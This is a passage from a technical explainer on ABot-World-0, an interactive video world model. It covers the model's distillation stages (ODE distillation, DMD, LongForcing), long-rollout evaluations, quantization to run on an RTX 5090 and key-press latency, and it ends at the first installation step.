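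$$\text{loss} = \lVert u(z_\lambda,\ \lambda,\ v_{0:t-1},\ a_{t:t+L-1},\ c) - (z-\epsilon) \rVert^2$$

The symbols mean the same as in the teacher's loss, except that $z$ is now a single chunk, the conditions include the real past frames $v_{0:t-1}$, and the keys cover only this chunk. $\lambda$ is still the share of clean video in the mixture.

The "teacher" in "teacher forcing" is the real video, which supplies a correct past at every point. The lab's teacher network provides only the student's starting weights.

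A causal mask stops tokens from attending to later chunks of frames. Attention scores each pair of tokens and converts the scores into weights. The mask replaces the score of every token in a later chunk with minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. In a clip of three chunks, tokens in chunk 1 can attend only to chunk 1, those in chunk 2 to chunks 1 and 2, and those in chunk 3 to all three. Within a chunk, attention still runs in both directions.

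The mask removes information that the copied weights relied on. The teacher could put a doorway in an early frame because a later frame showed the walker passing through it. The student has to generate either a doorway or a blank wall before any later frame exists, and then continue from there. Training on real past frames makes this adjustment easier, because a newly masked network generates poor video and would learn to continue poor video if the program used its output as the past.

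According to *Trajectory Forcing* (2026), a study of how causal video models use their past frames, teacher forcing is the standard training stage in current systems of this kind. Some developers use a variant called Diffusion Forcing, which also adds noise to the past frames so that the model does not learn to rely on every detail. *Trajectory Forcing* describes this as a partial remedy, since the noisy frames still come from real video. The model's own errors look different from noise. For example, a red jacket that gradually turns orange stays sharp, so training on noisy frames does little to prepare the model for that error.

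The ABot-World Team keeps the past frames clean at this stage. The resulting model is causal, but it still needs many denoising steps for each chunk and has only continued real video.

### ODE distillation: reaching the same result in fewer steps

A diffusion model needs many steps because its early estimates are averages of the possible results. Suppose a chunk could show a street lamp that is either lit (+1) or unlit (−1). The lamp's state can't be determined from nearly pure noise, so the model's best estimate is 0, a half-lit lamp. One full step would end there. After a small step, the latent leans slightly one way, the next estimate leans further, and the process ends at +1 or −1.

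The route from noise to result follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which gives the direction of change at every noise level. If the program adds no new randomness along the way, each noisy latent leads to exactly one clean result, its endpoint. ODE distillation trains a new model to predict that endpoint directly. In the example, the new model learns to output +1 for every noisy latent whose path leads to a lit lamp.

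To produce the training targets, the lab freezes the stage-one model and lets it follow its path to the end:

$$z_0^{c} = \Phi_{\theta_c,\, s \to 0}\left(z_s^{c};\ \mathcal{C}_t\right), \qquad \mathcal{C}_t = (v_{0:t-1},\ a_{t:t+L-1},\ c)$$

The new model then learns from the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODE}} = \mathbb{E}_{s,\, z_s^{c},\, \mathcal{C}_t}\left[\ \lVert f_\theta(z_s^{c},\ s,\ \mathcal{C}_t) - \operatorname{sg}(z_0^{c}) \rVert_2^2\ \right]$$

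The symbols have these meanings:

- $s$ is the noise level. It runs in the opposite direction to $\lambda$, so $s = 0$ means a clean chunk.
- $z_s^{c}$ is the partly denoised chunk at level $s$ on the frozen model's path. The raised $c$ stands for "causal".
- $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the context: the real past frames, the keys for this chunk, and the text and reference pictures.
- $\Phi_{\theta_c,\, s \to 0}$ is the whole journey from level $s$ to a clean chunk, using the frozen weights $\theta_c$.
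- $z_0^{c}$ is the endpoint of that journey.
- $f_\theta$ is the new model, which estimates the endpoint in one jump, and $\theta$ are the weights under training.
- $\operatorname{sg}$, short for "stop gradient", makes the program treat the endpoint as a fixed number, so that training moves the estimate towards the target and never the target towards the estimate.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over noise levels, chunks and contexts.

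A single jump from pure noise is still hard to get right, so few-step models usually make several. The program jumps to an estimate of the clean chunk, mixes in a smaller amount of noise, and jumps again. The ABot-World Team does not give the number of steps in its technical report. *Orbia* ran the released student with four steps, the same number as in *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*.

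The lab could have taken the endpoints from its two-way teacher, as some earlier projects did. Zhu and colleagues showed why that goes wrong. In a two-way model, the endpoint of an early frame depends partly on the noise in later frames, which a causal student never receives. The same noisy frame can therefore lead to a lit lamp in one training example and an unlit lamp in another. If both are equally common, the average squared error of an answer $x$ is

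$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)^2 = x^2 + 1,$$

which is smallest at $x = 0$. The student learns to draw the half-lit lamp, so distillation brings back the average that the many small steps had avoided. With a causal model as the source, the student receives everything that determines the endpoint, and each noisy chunk has one right answer.

Keyboard control adds to the problem because the lab's teacher also receives the complete list of key presses. Its version of an early frame could therefore depend on a turn the player makes two seconds later.

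Zhu and colleagues compared their method with Self Forcing, an earlier method that took its endpoints from a two-way teacher, using the same final-stage procedure for both. The causal source raised scores by 19.3 per cent for amount of movement, 16.7 per cent for following instructions, and 8.7 per cent on VisionReward, an automatic rating of video quality. The comparison covered general video generation, and the ABot-World Team has not repeated it with keyboard control.

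This method takes a lot of compute because the frozen model has to complete a full denoising run to produce each endpoint. *Causal Forcing++* (2026) replaces this stage with one that trains the model to give consistent outputs at neighbouring points on a path, which removes the need to generate and store whole paths in advance. It reports better quality and lower compute use. The ABot-World Team uses the older method.

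After ODE distillation, the student is causal and fast enough to run live. But it was trained with real video as its past frames, so its errors would accumulate when it continues from its own frames.

### Distribution matching distillation

The first two stages compare the student's output with one correct answer, but a long rollout has no single correct answer. If the student generates a bakery where the real clip has a bank, the bakery is not a mistake, and after half a minute hardly anything in the rollout would match the real clip. The last stage instead compares the student's rollouts as a group with the kind of video that the teacher would generate.

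The method, distribution matching distillation (DMD), comes from *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (2023), which used it to make an image generator work in a single step. Let $p_{\text{fake}}$ be the probability distribution of the student's output and $p_{\text{real}}$ the distribution it should match. DMD reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the first departs from the second:

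$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{fake}} \,\|\, p_{\text{real}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{fake}}}\left[\log p_{\text{fake}}(x) - \log p_{\text{real}}(x)\right]$$

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a whole picture or video. To train the student, however, the program needs only the gradient, which tells it how to change the weights. The gradient depends on two scores. The score of a distribution, $S(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x)$, is the direction in which a small change to $x$ would raise its probability fastest. A diffusion model supplies an estimate of the score whenever it removes noise, because denoising moves a picture towards more probable pictures. The paper's gradient is

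$$\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}} \simeq \mathbb{E}\left[\, w_s\, \alpha_s \left(S_{\text{fake}}(x_s, s) - S_{\text{real}}(x_s, s)\right) \frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta} \,\right]$$

Here $G_\theta(z)$ is the picture that the student makes from random input $z$, and $x_s$ is the same picture with noise added up to level $s$. $\alpha_s$ is the proportion of the original picture in that mixture, and $w_s$ sets how much each noise level counts. The last term describes how the picture changes when the student's weights change. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes each output in the direction $S_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{fake}}$.

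A single number can stand in for the picture. Suppose colour strength in the teacher's videos varies around 0 with a spread of 1, and the student's varies around 0.5 with the same spread. For normal distributions, the scores are

$$S_{\text{real}}(x) = -x, \qquad S_{\text{fake}}(x) = -(x - 0.5).$$

Their difference, $S_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{fake}}$, is −0.5 for every $x$, so every output moves towards weaker colour by the same amount until the student's average reaches 0 and the difference disappears. Subtracting the student's score preserves the natural variety in colour strength. If the program used the teacher's score alone, it would push every output towards 0, and all the videos would end up with the same colour strength.

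Each round of training has five steps:

1. The student generates an output.
2. The program adds noise to it. Without noise, the student's output may lie so far from the teacher's that the scores give no useful direction. *Multi-student Diffusion Distillation for Better One-step Generators* (2024) explains that comparing them at several noise levels makes the two distributions overlap more.
3. The frozen teacher estimates $S_{\text{real}}$, and a second diffusion network, often called the fake model, estimates $S_{\text{fake}}$.
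4. The program uses the difference to update the student.
5. The fake model trains on the student's latest output with the ordinary denoising loss, because the distribution it estimates has just changed.

If the fake model falls behind the student, the difference between the scores no longer gives the right direction for updating the student. DMD2, a later version of the method, therefore updates the fake model several times for each student update.

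Reverse divergence also penalises implausible video far more than missing variety. Suppose half of the teacher's clips show streets and half show fields. A student that generates only streets has a divergence of $\log 2$, about 0.69, but the divergence is infinite if even one per cent of the student's output is something the teacher would never generate. The original method added a second loss, which compared the student's output directly with a small set of the teacher's pictures, partly to keep rarer pictures from disappearing. The ABot-World Team notes that LongForcing needs no such frame-by-frame matching, but does not report whether the student's scenery is less varied than the teacher's.

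### From Self Forcing to LongForcing

DMD can correct drift only if the student's outputs contain it during training. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the student by running it exactly as it runs in live use. The student continues its own earlier chunks through the KV cache, and DMD corrects the resulting video. Huang and colleagues report that this removes the mismatch between training and use, and that the model streams in real time on one RTX 4090.

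However, the mismatch disappears only over the length of the training rollout. If the teacher covers five seconds, or about seven chunks, then after two minutes of play the student is continuing frames that carry the errors of 160 chunks, and it was never trained on such frames. Causal Forcing has the same limit because it keeps Self Forcing's final stage.

LongForcing lengthens the rollouts and the span over which the teacher corrects them. The ABot-World Team gives no equation for it, but the description fits the DMD gradient above if the output is a long video instead of one picture. The student generates chunk after chunk from its own earlier output. The teacher and the fake model then receive the long rollout, with noise added, and the difference between their scores determines how the student is corrected.

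Some faults are noticeable only over a longer span. If each chunk is one per cent more saturated than the last, the colours are about 7 per cent too strong after seven chunks, which could pass for normal variation between videos. After 40 chunks, or 30 seconds, they are 49 per cent too strong. Because the teacher attends to the whole rollout, it can also compare the last frame with the first, even when the student's cache no longer contains the beginning. The student can't make that comparison during play, but it can learn behaviour that prevents the fault, such as keeping colours at a normal strength whatever the recent frames look like.

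The order of the stages reduces computation, because a 40-chunk rollout takes 2,000 runs of the network at 50 steps per chunk but only 160 at four. The teacher also has to learn what a long video normally looks like, and the ABot-World Team lists training on long sequences as part of the teacher's preparation.

The ABot-World Team cites earlier work on long rollouts. LongLive and Self-Forcing++ train models on their own output to generate longer video, while Context Forcing uses a teacher with a long context and gives the model a memory with slow and fast parts. LongForcing combines this line of work with keyboard control in a small model. The team has not compared LongForcing with any of the three earlier methods, so nobody can say whether it is better.

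The lab also doesn't report the length of the training rollouts, which is the most important setting for anyone who wants to repeat the work. It says only, in the paper's conclusion, that a 60-second test "extends beyond the training horizon". The student therefore trained on rollouts of less than a minute, or fewer than 80 chunks, while a day of play takes 115,200 chunks.

A simple model shows how training on such short runs could nevertheless support very long ones. Let $e_k$ be the size of the error after chunk $k$. Each chunk passes on a share $\rho$ of the existing error and adds a new error $\delta$:

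$$e_{k+1} = \rho\, e_k + \delta$$

If $\rho = 1$ and $\delta$ is one per cent, the error grows by one percentage point per chunk and reaches 80 per cent after a minute. If the student has learned to remove a tenth of the existing error in each chunk, $\rho$ is 0.9, and the error levels off at $\delta/(1-\rho)$, or 10 per cent, and stays there for an hour or a day. If errors follow this pattern, training needs to last only long enough to teach the student to recover from the errors it typically makes. Amap describes the aim similarly, as keeping the output within a "stable world distribution". The lab has not measured whether errors in ABot-World-0 level off like this, and a rare error that the student never encountered in training could still push it into frames from which it does not recover.

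### The 60-second comparison

The lab tested LongForcing against a version of Causal Forcing that it had adapted to its own interactive model. Both students trained on their own rollouts, and both finished with DMD. They differed in the span of the teacher's supervision, which was longer for LongForcing. The lab then had each generate 60-second rollouts under the same protocol and measured the frames in four ways:

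- HPSv3 is an automatic score that predicts how much people would like a picture. Higher is better.
- The high-saturation pixel ratio is the share of pixels with very strong colour. Lower is better.
- The perceptual blur score rises as the picture loses sharpness.
- The patch repeat ratio rises when the same small pieces of texture recur across the picture, as they do when a model fills a hillside with copies of one rock.

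The two students differed more as the rollouts went on. In the second half, the baseline's HPSv3 score fell steadily, while its saturation, blur and repetition rose. The student with LongForcing kept a higher HPSv3 score and lower values on the other three measures.

This is the best evidence for LongForcing, because both students come from the same lab's model and the gap appears late in the rollout, as the theory predicts. It also shows that a student can train on its own output and still decay within a minute. However, the lab presents the result as average curves without saying how many rollouts they include or how much those rollouts varied. It also doesn't say whether both students had the same amount of computing time. Longer training rollouts take more computing time, so some of the gap could come from extra training.

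*Trajectory Forcing* offers another explanation for such decay. It notes that colour shifts and blur remain even in models that train on their own rollouts, and concludes that the mismatch between training and use cannot be the only cause. It highlights that the model receives only the finished frames of earlier chunks and nothing from the denoising that produced them. The lab's comparison supports the view that the length of supervision matters, but does not rule out a second cause. The lab has not reported how much decay remains with LongForcing compared with real video.

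All four measures also score single frames. A model whose one-minute video froze on a good frame after the first second would do well on them, although it would be useless for play. Frozen video is a common symptom of drift, so measuring movement and response to the keys would have made the comparison much stronger.

### Runs of an hour and a day

The lab provides examples instead of measurements for longer periods. Its technical report shows five one-hour runs and four day-long runs as strips of timestamped frames. One day-long run follows a white-haired hunter up a rocky slope. The ABot-World Team reports that the scenes stay recognizable, the characters keep moving, and the picture does not degrade into noise, repeated texture or a still image.

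The frames make rapid, permanent collapse very unlikely, because a model that decayed after a minute, as Amap says most do, could not produce a clean frame many hours later. But the picture could still deteriorate for several minutes and recover between two samples. At 16 frames per second, an hour contains 57,600 frames and a day almost 1.4 million. The ABot-World Team limits its claim to no visible collapse "at the evaluated timestamps". It does not state how many long runs the lab made or how it chose the nine examples, so the examples can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

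Amap's public claims go further. In July, it announced stable generation for over an hour "without quality drop". According to 钟, the company's own test of the Studio ran for more than an hour without crashing, and the pictures stayed about as good as the first frame. In August, Amap announced 24-hour runs and claimed that physical consistency and responsiveness stay stable all day. Sampled frames cannot confirm responsiveness, because checking it requires the key presses and the video that follows them. A convincing test would repeat the same short series of commands every hour and compare how accurately the model follows them.

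The August announcement also refers to an "updated" ABot-World-0 and to "the new training". The lab released the model's weights on 9 July, and neither the announcement nor the technical report states whether those weights produced the day-long runs. The July version may therefore not run as well for a day.

### Why the lab avoids anchoring to the first frames

Developers can also slow drift by keeping the first frames permanently in the KV cache as an attention sink, which the model can draw on when it generates each new chunk. The first frames contain no accumulated errors, so they give the model a reference for the right colours and textures.

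According to the ABot-World Team, anchoring delays drift, but too much of it ties the video to the opening picture. Suppose a run begins in a green forest and the player walks towards a desert. If every chunk draws on the forest frames, trees and green light may keep returning, and the player may never reach open sand. The team calls this "scene lock-in". In some systems, the user can escape it by changing the text description during the run. The team designed LongForcing to train the model to keep the picture stable, so that new scenery can appear without a new description.

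The reasoning is sound, but the lab has not tested it directly. The 60-second comparison does not include a model with an attention sink, and it does not measure how much the scenery changes. A suitable test would give models with and without an attention sink the same starting picture and commands, then measure how far the scenery moves away from that picture and how much the quality falls.

ABot-World-0 also anchors its output with reference pictures, which fix the character's appearance, and a text description, which applies to every chunk. Both constrain the model less than a permanent view of the first frames would, since neither specifies the layout of the scene. But they make the long runs harder to interpret. If the description mentions a hunter on a rocky slope, the model receives that description again for the last chunk of a 24-hour run. A frame from hour 24 that shows a hunter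 on a rocky slope may therefore reflect only the text and the reference pictures, and nothing from the previous 23 hours.

### A stable picture and a stable world

A run can stay sharp for a day even if the world in it doesn't stay consistent. For example, if a player leaves a square with a fountain and returns five minutes later, the model may replace the fountain with a statue. Every frame would still score well for sharpness, colour and texture, and the strip of sampled frames would look convincing.

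The ABot-World Team takes its long runs as a sign that the model has learned "persistent and stateful" dynamics, meaning that earlier events continue to shape later ones. The sampled frames do not establish this, because a model that retained nothing beyond the last few seconds could produce the same frames if it always generated a plausible next chunk from the text and the latest frames. The 60-second comparison tests picture quality, and the hour-long and day-long examples test whether the picture stays intact and the movement continues. Neither tests whether a place stays the same, which the lab measures separately with revisit tasks.

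LongForcing could help keep objects consistent when they briefly leave the view. If a training rollout turns away from the fountain and back again, the teacher attends to both views at once and gives a low probability to a clip in which the fountain becomes a statue. The correction then pushes the student towards keeping the fountain. But the student can follow that correction only while the frames that show the fountain are still in its cache, however long the teacher's span is.

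## Fitting the model onto one RTX 5090

Few-step distillation makes the student much faster, but it is not enough to get the model running on an RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory. *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* gives measurements for seven versions of the program, each with one change from the previous version. All of them generate one 1280×704 video at a time.

| Version | Transformer (ms per chunk) | Decoder (ms per chunk) | Frames per second | Peak memory (GiB) |
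|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | – | Out of memory |
| With SageAttention2 | – | – | – | Out of memory |
| With LightVAE added | 1,191.1 | 78.3 | 9.117 | 20.491 |
| With FP8 added | 845.2 | 76.0 | 12.405 | 15.925 |
| With Fast-RoPE added | 786.9 | 71.7 | 13.269 | 19.281 |
| MXFP6 in place of FP8 | 718.3 | 86.0 | 14.098 | 18.287 |
| MXFP4 in place of MXFP6 | 638.8 | 73.0 | 15.831 | 17.148 |

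FP8 is the lab's default. The two MXFP formats are faster options.

### Faster attention

Attention consists mainly of two large multiplications. The first multiplies queries, which encode what information is relevant to each token, by keys. The second multiplies the resulting weights by values. The program performs both for all 2,640 tokens of a chunk in every layer at every denoising step.

*SageAttention2* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does both multiplications with fewer bits. It converts queries and keys to whole numbers from −7 to 7, which fit in four bits, and weights and values to FP8. To convert a group of numbers to four bits, it divides them all by a common scale, chosen so that the largest becomes 7, and rounds the results.

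This goes badly wrong when the numbers share a large offset. Suppose three tokens have the values 13.4, 14.0 and 14.6 in the same place in their lists. The scale is 14.6/7, or about 2.09, and the rounded values are 6, 7 and 7, so two different tokens now look the same. If the program first subtracts the average, 14.0, the remainders are −0.6, 0 and 0.6, which become −7, 0 and 7 and stay distinct. Zhang and colleagues call this smoothing. It leaves the result of attention intact because the score of a query $q$ and a key $k$ splits into three parts:

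$$q \cdot k = (q-\bar q)\cdot(k-\bar k) \;+\; \bar q\cdot(k-\bar k) \;+\; q\cdot\bar k$$

Here $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ are the averages. Only the first part needs the large four-bit multiplication. The second takes little compute because a whole block of queries shares one average. The third is the same for every key, so it shifts all of a query's scores equally and doesn't change the attention weights.

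Zhang and colleagues found that cruder four-bit rounding made one video model generate a complete blur. Their method needs no retraining. On an RTX 4090, it ran attention about three times as fast as FlashAttention2, a widely used alternative, and made a 5-billion-parameter video model run 1.8 times as fast overall, with negligible loss of quality. They also offer a variant that uses eight bits for queries and keys. The ABot-World-0 lab does not say which variant it runs.

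There is also no measurement of how much SageAttention2 speeds up ABot-World-0. Neither the base model nor the version with only faster attention fits on the card, so there are no times to compare.

### A smaller decoder

The first version that fits replaces the VAE's decoder. *LightVAE*, a page of compact decoders from the fast video generation project LightX2V, compares the original Wan2.2 decoder with a small replacement called taew2_2. For a test video on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre card, the original used 12.3 GB and took 3.13 seconds, while taew2_2 used 0.4 GB and took 0.09 seconds.

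These figures also explain the memory failure. The first working version of ABot-World-0 peaks at 20.5 GiB (a GiB is about 7 per cent more than a GB). Adding back the roughly 12 GB that a small decoder saves would bring the total to about 32 GiB, the card's entire capacity. This estimate is rough because the test video may have been a different size and the parts of a program don't all reach peak memory use at once.

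AMAP CV Lab made its decoder, LightVAE, by simplifying and pruning the original, and modeled it on the taew2_2 family. LightX2V uses the same name for a different network, which works only with the older Wan2.1. But the decoder file in AMAP CV Lab's download is taew2_2 itself, so it may not be exactly the one used in the measurements.

The small network has 11.4 million parameters and runs about 50 times as fast as the full VAE, according to YiYiXu's *taew2_2*. In LightX2V's comparison, the small decoder's filters cover a single frame, while the original's span several. LightX2V rates the small decoder's picture quality as average, with possible loss of detail. It rates its own retrained version of taew2_2 as close to the original decoder in quality, with the same speed and size as taew2_2. The ABot-World-0 lab has not published a comparison of pictures from its two decoders.

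The decoder also has to join each chunk to the next. Developers of the Diffusers library, for which YiYiXu adapted the model, found that the full VAE produces visible faults if it decodes each chunk independently. Their program therefore decodes each chunk together with the previous one, according to diffusers' *Add the ABot-World streaming/interactive blockset*. The small decoder can instead keep its own cache, so it decodes only the new latent frames.

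The lab also saves memory by moving parts of the model off the card when they are idle. For example, the text encoder isn't needed during a walk if the scene description stays the same, so it can stay in the computer's main memory. Moving a network back takes time, and the lab tries to keep this from adding to the delay between a key press and the picture. None of the seven versions isolates this technique, so its effect is unknown.

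### Eight bits per weight

Most of the transformer's parameters are in its linear layers, which multiply lists of numbers by large tables of weights. The base model uses 16 bits for each weight. FP8 uses 8 bits for each number. One bit holds the sign, and in the common variant four hold the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and three hold its significant digits. The graphics card can multiply FP8 numbers faster and has half as much data to move.

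FP8 cuts the transformer's time per chunk by 29 per cent, from 1,191 to 845 milliseconds. It also saves 4.6 GiB of memory, close to the 4.7 GiB (5 GB) expected from storing five billion weights with one byte less each.

The text encoder and the VAE stay at higher precision because rounding affects them more. *Model Quantization Techniques*, a guide from the LightX2V project, whose methods the lab follows, also lists FP8 as an option for the text encoder. Using it in ABot-World-0 would save memory but hardly any time during play.

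### The cache and its time positions

Without its fixed limit, the KV cache would exceed the card's 32 GiB of memory after 36 chunks, or about half a minute of play. Wan2.2-TI2V-5B has 30 attention layers, and for every token each layer stores a key and a value of 3,072 numbers each. At two bytes per number, a chunk takes up about 0.9 GiB. The lab does not say how many chunks the limited cache holds. It also explored storing the cache with fewer bits but published no measurements.

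Fast-RoPE reduces the work of giving each token its position in time. After an hour of play at one chunk per second, the newest latent frame would be number 10,800. Rotary position embedding affects an attention score only through the difference between two positions, so the program can number frames by their place in the cache instead. Frames 10,797 and 10,800 could become 17 and 20, which are still three apart.

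According to the ABot-World Team, re-anchoring the positions this way avoids repeating the rotation over the whole visible past as the run advances. It should also keep new frames close to the character's reference pictures, whose positions are fixed just below zero. The team also added a faster rotation routine derived from a project called Helios. Together, the changes save 58 milliseconds per chunk, or 7 per cent of the transformer's time.

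However, peak memory rises from 15.9 to 19.3 GiB in the same step. The ABot-World Team says only that peak memory depends on "the complete runtime configuration". Renumbering frames should take almost no memory. The program might be storing rotated copies of the keys, and copies for about 22 latent frames would account for the increase. Or the lab might have moved fewer parts of the model off the card in this version. The cause matters to anyone short of memory, because FP8 without Fast-RoPE needs 3.4 GiB less and is only 6.5 per cent slower.

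### Six and four bits

With so few bits, if a whole table of weights shared a single scale, one large weight could cause thousands of small ones to be rounded to zero. MXFP6 and MXFP4 are microscaling formats, which give each small block of numbers its own scale, so a large weight affects only its own block. PyTorch's *Faster Diffusion on Blackwell* gives typical block sizes of 16 or 32 numbers and explains that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the one in the RTX 5090, support such formats directly.

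The memory savings again match the arithmetic. With an eight-bit scale for every 32 weights, MXFP6 should need 1.0 GiB less than FP8, and MXFP4 2.2 GiB less. The lab measured savings of 1.0 and 2.1 GiB.

The gain in speed is smaller. Halving the bits from FP8 to MXFP4 cuts the transformer's time by 19 per cent. NVIDIA reports that on an RTX 5090, a four-bit format ran the linear layers of the image model FLUX up to 3.1 times as fast as FP8. If FP8 doubled the speed of ABot-World-0's linear layers, as it does for matrix multiplication on an RTX 4090, those layers took 692 milliseconds per chunk at 16 bits and 346 in FP8. MXFP4 saves another 148 milliseconds, which would make them roughly 1.7 times as fast as in FP8.

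The gain is probably smaller partly because the program must convert each layer's input to four bits before multiplying. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* notes that this conversion adds significant overhead in smaller layers unless it happens inside the multiplication routine.

By the same estimate, attention and the transformer's other work take about 441 milliseconds per chunk regardless of the weight format. Even if the linear layers took no time, the model would reach only about 21 frames per second. Any large further speedup would have to come from faster attention, a shorter cache or fewer denoising steps.

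### Which versions keep up with playback

The lab's frame rates measure how fast the program generates video, which may differ from its intended playback speed. At 13.269 frames per second, the default version takes 0.904 seconds to produce a chunk of 12 frames. The transformer and decoder account for 0.859 seconds, which leaves about 46 milliseconds. The remainder is 46 or 47 milliseconds for every version that runs, so each chunk has a fixed overhead. The lab does not explain this overhead, but it probably covers tasks such as preparing the key signal and passing on the finished frames.

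Neither the technical report nor the download page gives a separate playback rate. The best public indication comes from YiYiXu, whose adaptation saves its video at 12 frames per second and describes a chunk as about one second long. At that rate, the program has one second to generate each chunk:

- The 16-bit version needs 1.32 seconds, so playback would stop for a third of a second after every chunk.
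- FP8 without Fast-RoPE finishes with 33 milliseconds to spare, and Fast-RoPE raises this margin to 96 milliseconds.
- MXFP6 has 149 milliseconds to spare and MXFP4 has 242.

At 16 frames per second, a chunk lasts 0.75 seconds. MXFP4 takes 8 milliseconds too long to produce one, which few people would notice, while default FP8 takes 154 milliseconds too long. If 12 frames per second is the natural speed, playing the video at 16 would also make people in it walk a third too fast. So a player with the default version loses nothing by staying at 12, although that looks less smooth than the original Wan2.2's 24 frames per second.

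### Why a key press takes about a second to show

The ABot-World Team defines action-to-first-frame latency as the time from a key press until the program has decoded the corresponding chunk and its first frame is available. The team reports a single figure of 1.2 seconds and doesn't say which number format it used or whether the figure is an average.

Most of the delay depends on when the player presses the key, because a key pressed during a chunk has to wait for the next one. A turn appears after one chunk if the player presses L just before the program reads the keys, and after two if the player presses it just afterwards.

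The lab has not published a range for the delay, but its frame rates imply one. This assumes that the program reads the keys only at the start of a chunk, starts each chunk as soon as the previous one is finished, and shows frames immediately. The shortest delay is then one chunk time, the longest is two, and the average for key presses at random moments is one and a half.

| Version | Shortest delay (s) | Average delay (s) | Longest delay (s) |
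|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.32 | 1.97 | 2.63 |
| FP8 | 0.97 | 1.45 | 1.93 |
| FP8 with Fast-RoPE (default) | 0.90 | 1.36 | 1.81 |
| MXFP6 with Fast-RoPE | 0.85 | 1.28 | 1.70 |
| MXFP4 with Fast-RoPE | 0.76 | 1.14 | 1.52 |

The official delay of 1.2 seconds is closest to the average for MXFP4, but it could also be a short delay in FP8 plus some time in the interface. It is very unlikely to be an upper limit, because even with MXFP4 about four key presses in ten would take longer.

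Releasing a key takes just as long to have an effect. A player who lets go of W at the wrong moment in the default version keeps walking for 1.8 seconds, or about 2.5 metres at a normal pace. Very short taps may have no effect, because the Diffusers program checks only which keys are currently down. It misses a key that the player presses and releases between checks, unless the interface records the press.

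Playing the video at a fixed 12 frames per second changes the delays again. The default version generates chunks slightly faster than they play. If it never paused, finished video would pile up, and after about ten chunks a new key press would take an extra second to affect the screen. A well-designed interface would start generating each chunk so that it was ready just as the previous one ended. The program would then read the keys only once a second, so the default version's delay would range from 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, and the average for MXFP4 would rise to about 1.26 seconds.

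### What smaller chunks would cost

Smaller chunks would shorten the delay, and the smallest possible chunk is one latent frame. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), a survey of ways to speed up diffusion models, compares two versions of Self Forcing, the method that trains a model on its own output. The version with larger chunks generates 17.0 frames per second and delivers the first frame after 0.69 seconds. The version that generates one latent frame at a time delivers the first after 0.45 seconds but generates only 8.9 frames per second, which is too slow for playback at 16 frames per second.

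*Streaming Autoregressive Video Generation via Diagonal Distillation* (2026) reports the same pattern for a faster model. Generating chunks of three latent frames gives 31 frames per second with a delay of 0.37 seconds. Generating one latent frame at a time cuts the delay to 0.25 seconds, but it also lowers the speed to 16.5 frames per second and produces worse video.

If ABot-World-0 slowed down by the same proportion as Self Forcing, the default version would fall from 13.3 to about 7 frames per second. A key press would show on screen in 0.6 to 1.2 seconds instead of 0.9 to 1.8, but the model would generate frames too slowly for playback at 12 frames per second. The lab's choice of steady motion over a faster response is reasonable for walking through scenery, but it would suit a fighting game badly.

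Fewer denoising steps would ease the trade-off. *Causal Forcing++* generates one latent frame at a time, in two steps. Compared with earlier models that generate chunks in four steps, it halves the delay to the first frame and generates about 1.4 times as many frames per second, with comparable quality. The ABot-World-0 lab has not published a version with two steps or with smaller chunks.

These published delays are not directly comparable with the lab's 1.2 seconds. Self Forcing's 0.69 seconds is about the time it needs to generate 12 frames at 17 per second, so it leaves out any wait for a chunk already in progress. The equivalent for ABot-World-0 is its shortest delay, 0.76 to 0.90 seconds. *Accelerating Inference in Diffusion and Flow-Matching Models* (2026), another survey, recommends reporting the delay of the first chunk separately from the steady frame rate. Players of an interactive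 model also need to know the delay after a key press in mid-run.

### The 16-frame headline

The lab advertises 16 frames per second, a 1.2-second delay and about 19 GiB of memory together, but no single version produced all three figures. The version that reaches 15.8 frames per second uses MXFP4 and peaks at 17.1 GiB. The default FP8 version peaks at 19.3 GiB and reaches 13.3 frames per second. The ABot-World Team states that its summary covers a range of settings and writes "up to 16 FPS". On its download page, AMAP CV Lab omits both "up to" and the number format. Amap's August announcement of 24-hour runs gives no frame rate, delay or number format.

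The lab has published no measurements of picture quality for any of the formats, so it's unclear whether MXFP4 looks as good as FP8. The lab calls FP8 "quality-oriented", which implies that the faster formats look worse, but it doesn't show by how much. It also doesn't say which format it used for its benchmark scores or its day-long runs, so those results may not hold at 16 frames per second.

Results from other models suggest that four-bit models can work but need checking. According to NVIDIA, the language model DeepSeek-R1 stayed within about one per cent of its FP8 scores in NVFP4, NVIDIA's four-bit format. MXFP4, which the ABot-World-0 lab used, did consistently worse than NVFP4. For FLUX, NVIDIA checked picture quality with automatic scores and used quantization-aware training, in which a model is trained with rounded numbers so that its weights adapt to them. The ABot-World-0 lab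 rounded its model's numbers after training and leaves quantization-aware training for future work.

Rounding is also riskier in a rollout than in a single picture, because its errors can accumulate. Even if the student removes a tenth of the existing error in each chunk, the total would settle at 10 per cent if each chunk added 1 per cent of new error, and at 20 per cent if coarser rounding raised that to 2 per cent. Comparing single frames might not reveal this. A better test would be to run the model in each format for several minutes, with the same starting picture and key presses, and then compare picture quality and response to the keys.

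People who download the model may not find it easy to choose between the formats. AMAP CV Lab lists a single file of transformer weights and describes no setting for FP8, MXFP6 or MXFP4. One file could serve every format, because a program can convert weights as it loads them, and the lab credits two projects that provide tools for this, LightX2V and AngelSlim. But the lab's page gives no instructions for reproducing the 16 frames per second it advertises. YiYiXu's example loads the model in 16 bits with the full VAE, so it is unlikely to reach the lab's speeds either.

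## Installing the model and playing with it

People can play with ABot-World-0 through the lab's program on a local graphics card, in a browser on a hosted service, or from Python code.

### Installing the lab's program

AMAP CV Lab tested the installation on one system, a computer with Ubuntu 22.04 (a version of Linux), an RTX 5090 and version 13.3 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its cards. The steps are:

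1. Copy the code from the GitHub repository amap-cvlab/ABot-World with `git clone`, and open the new `ABot-World` folder.
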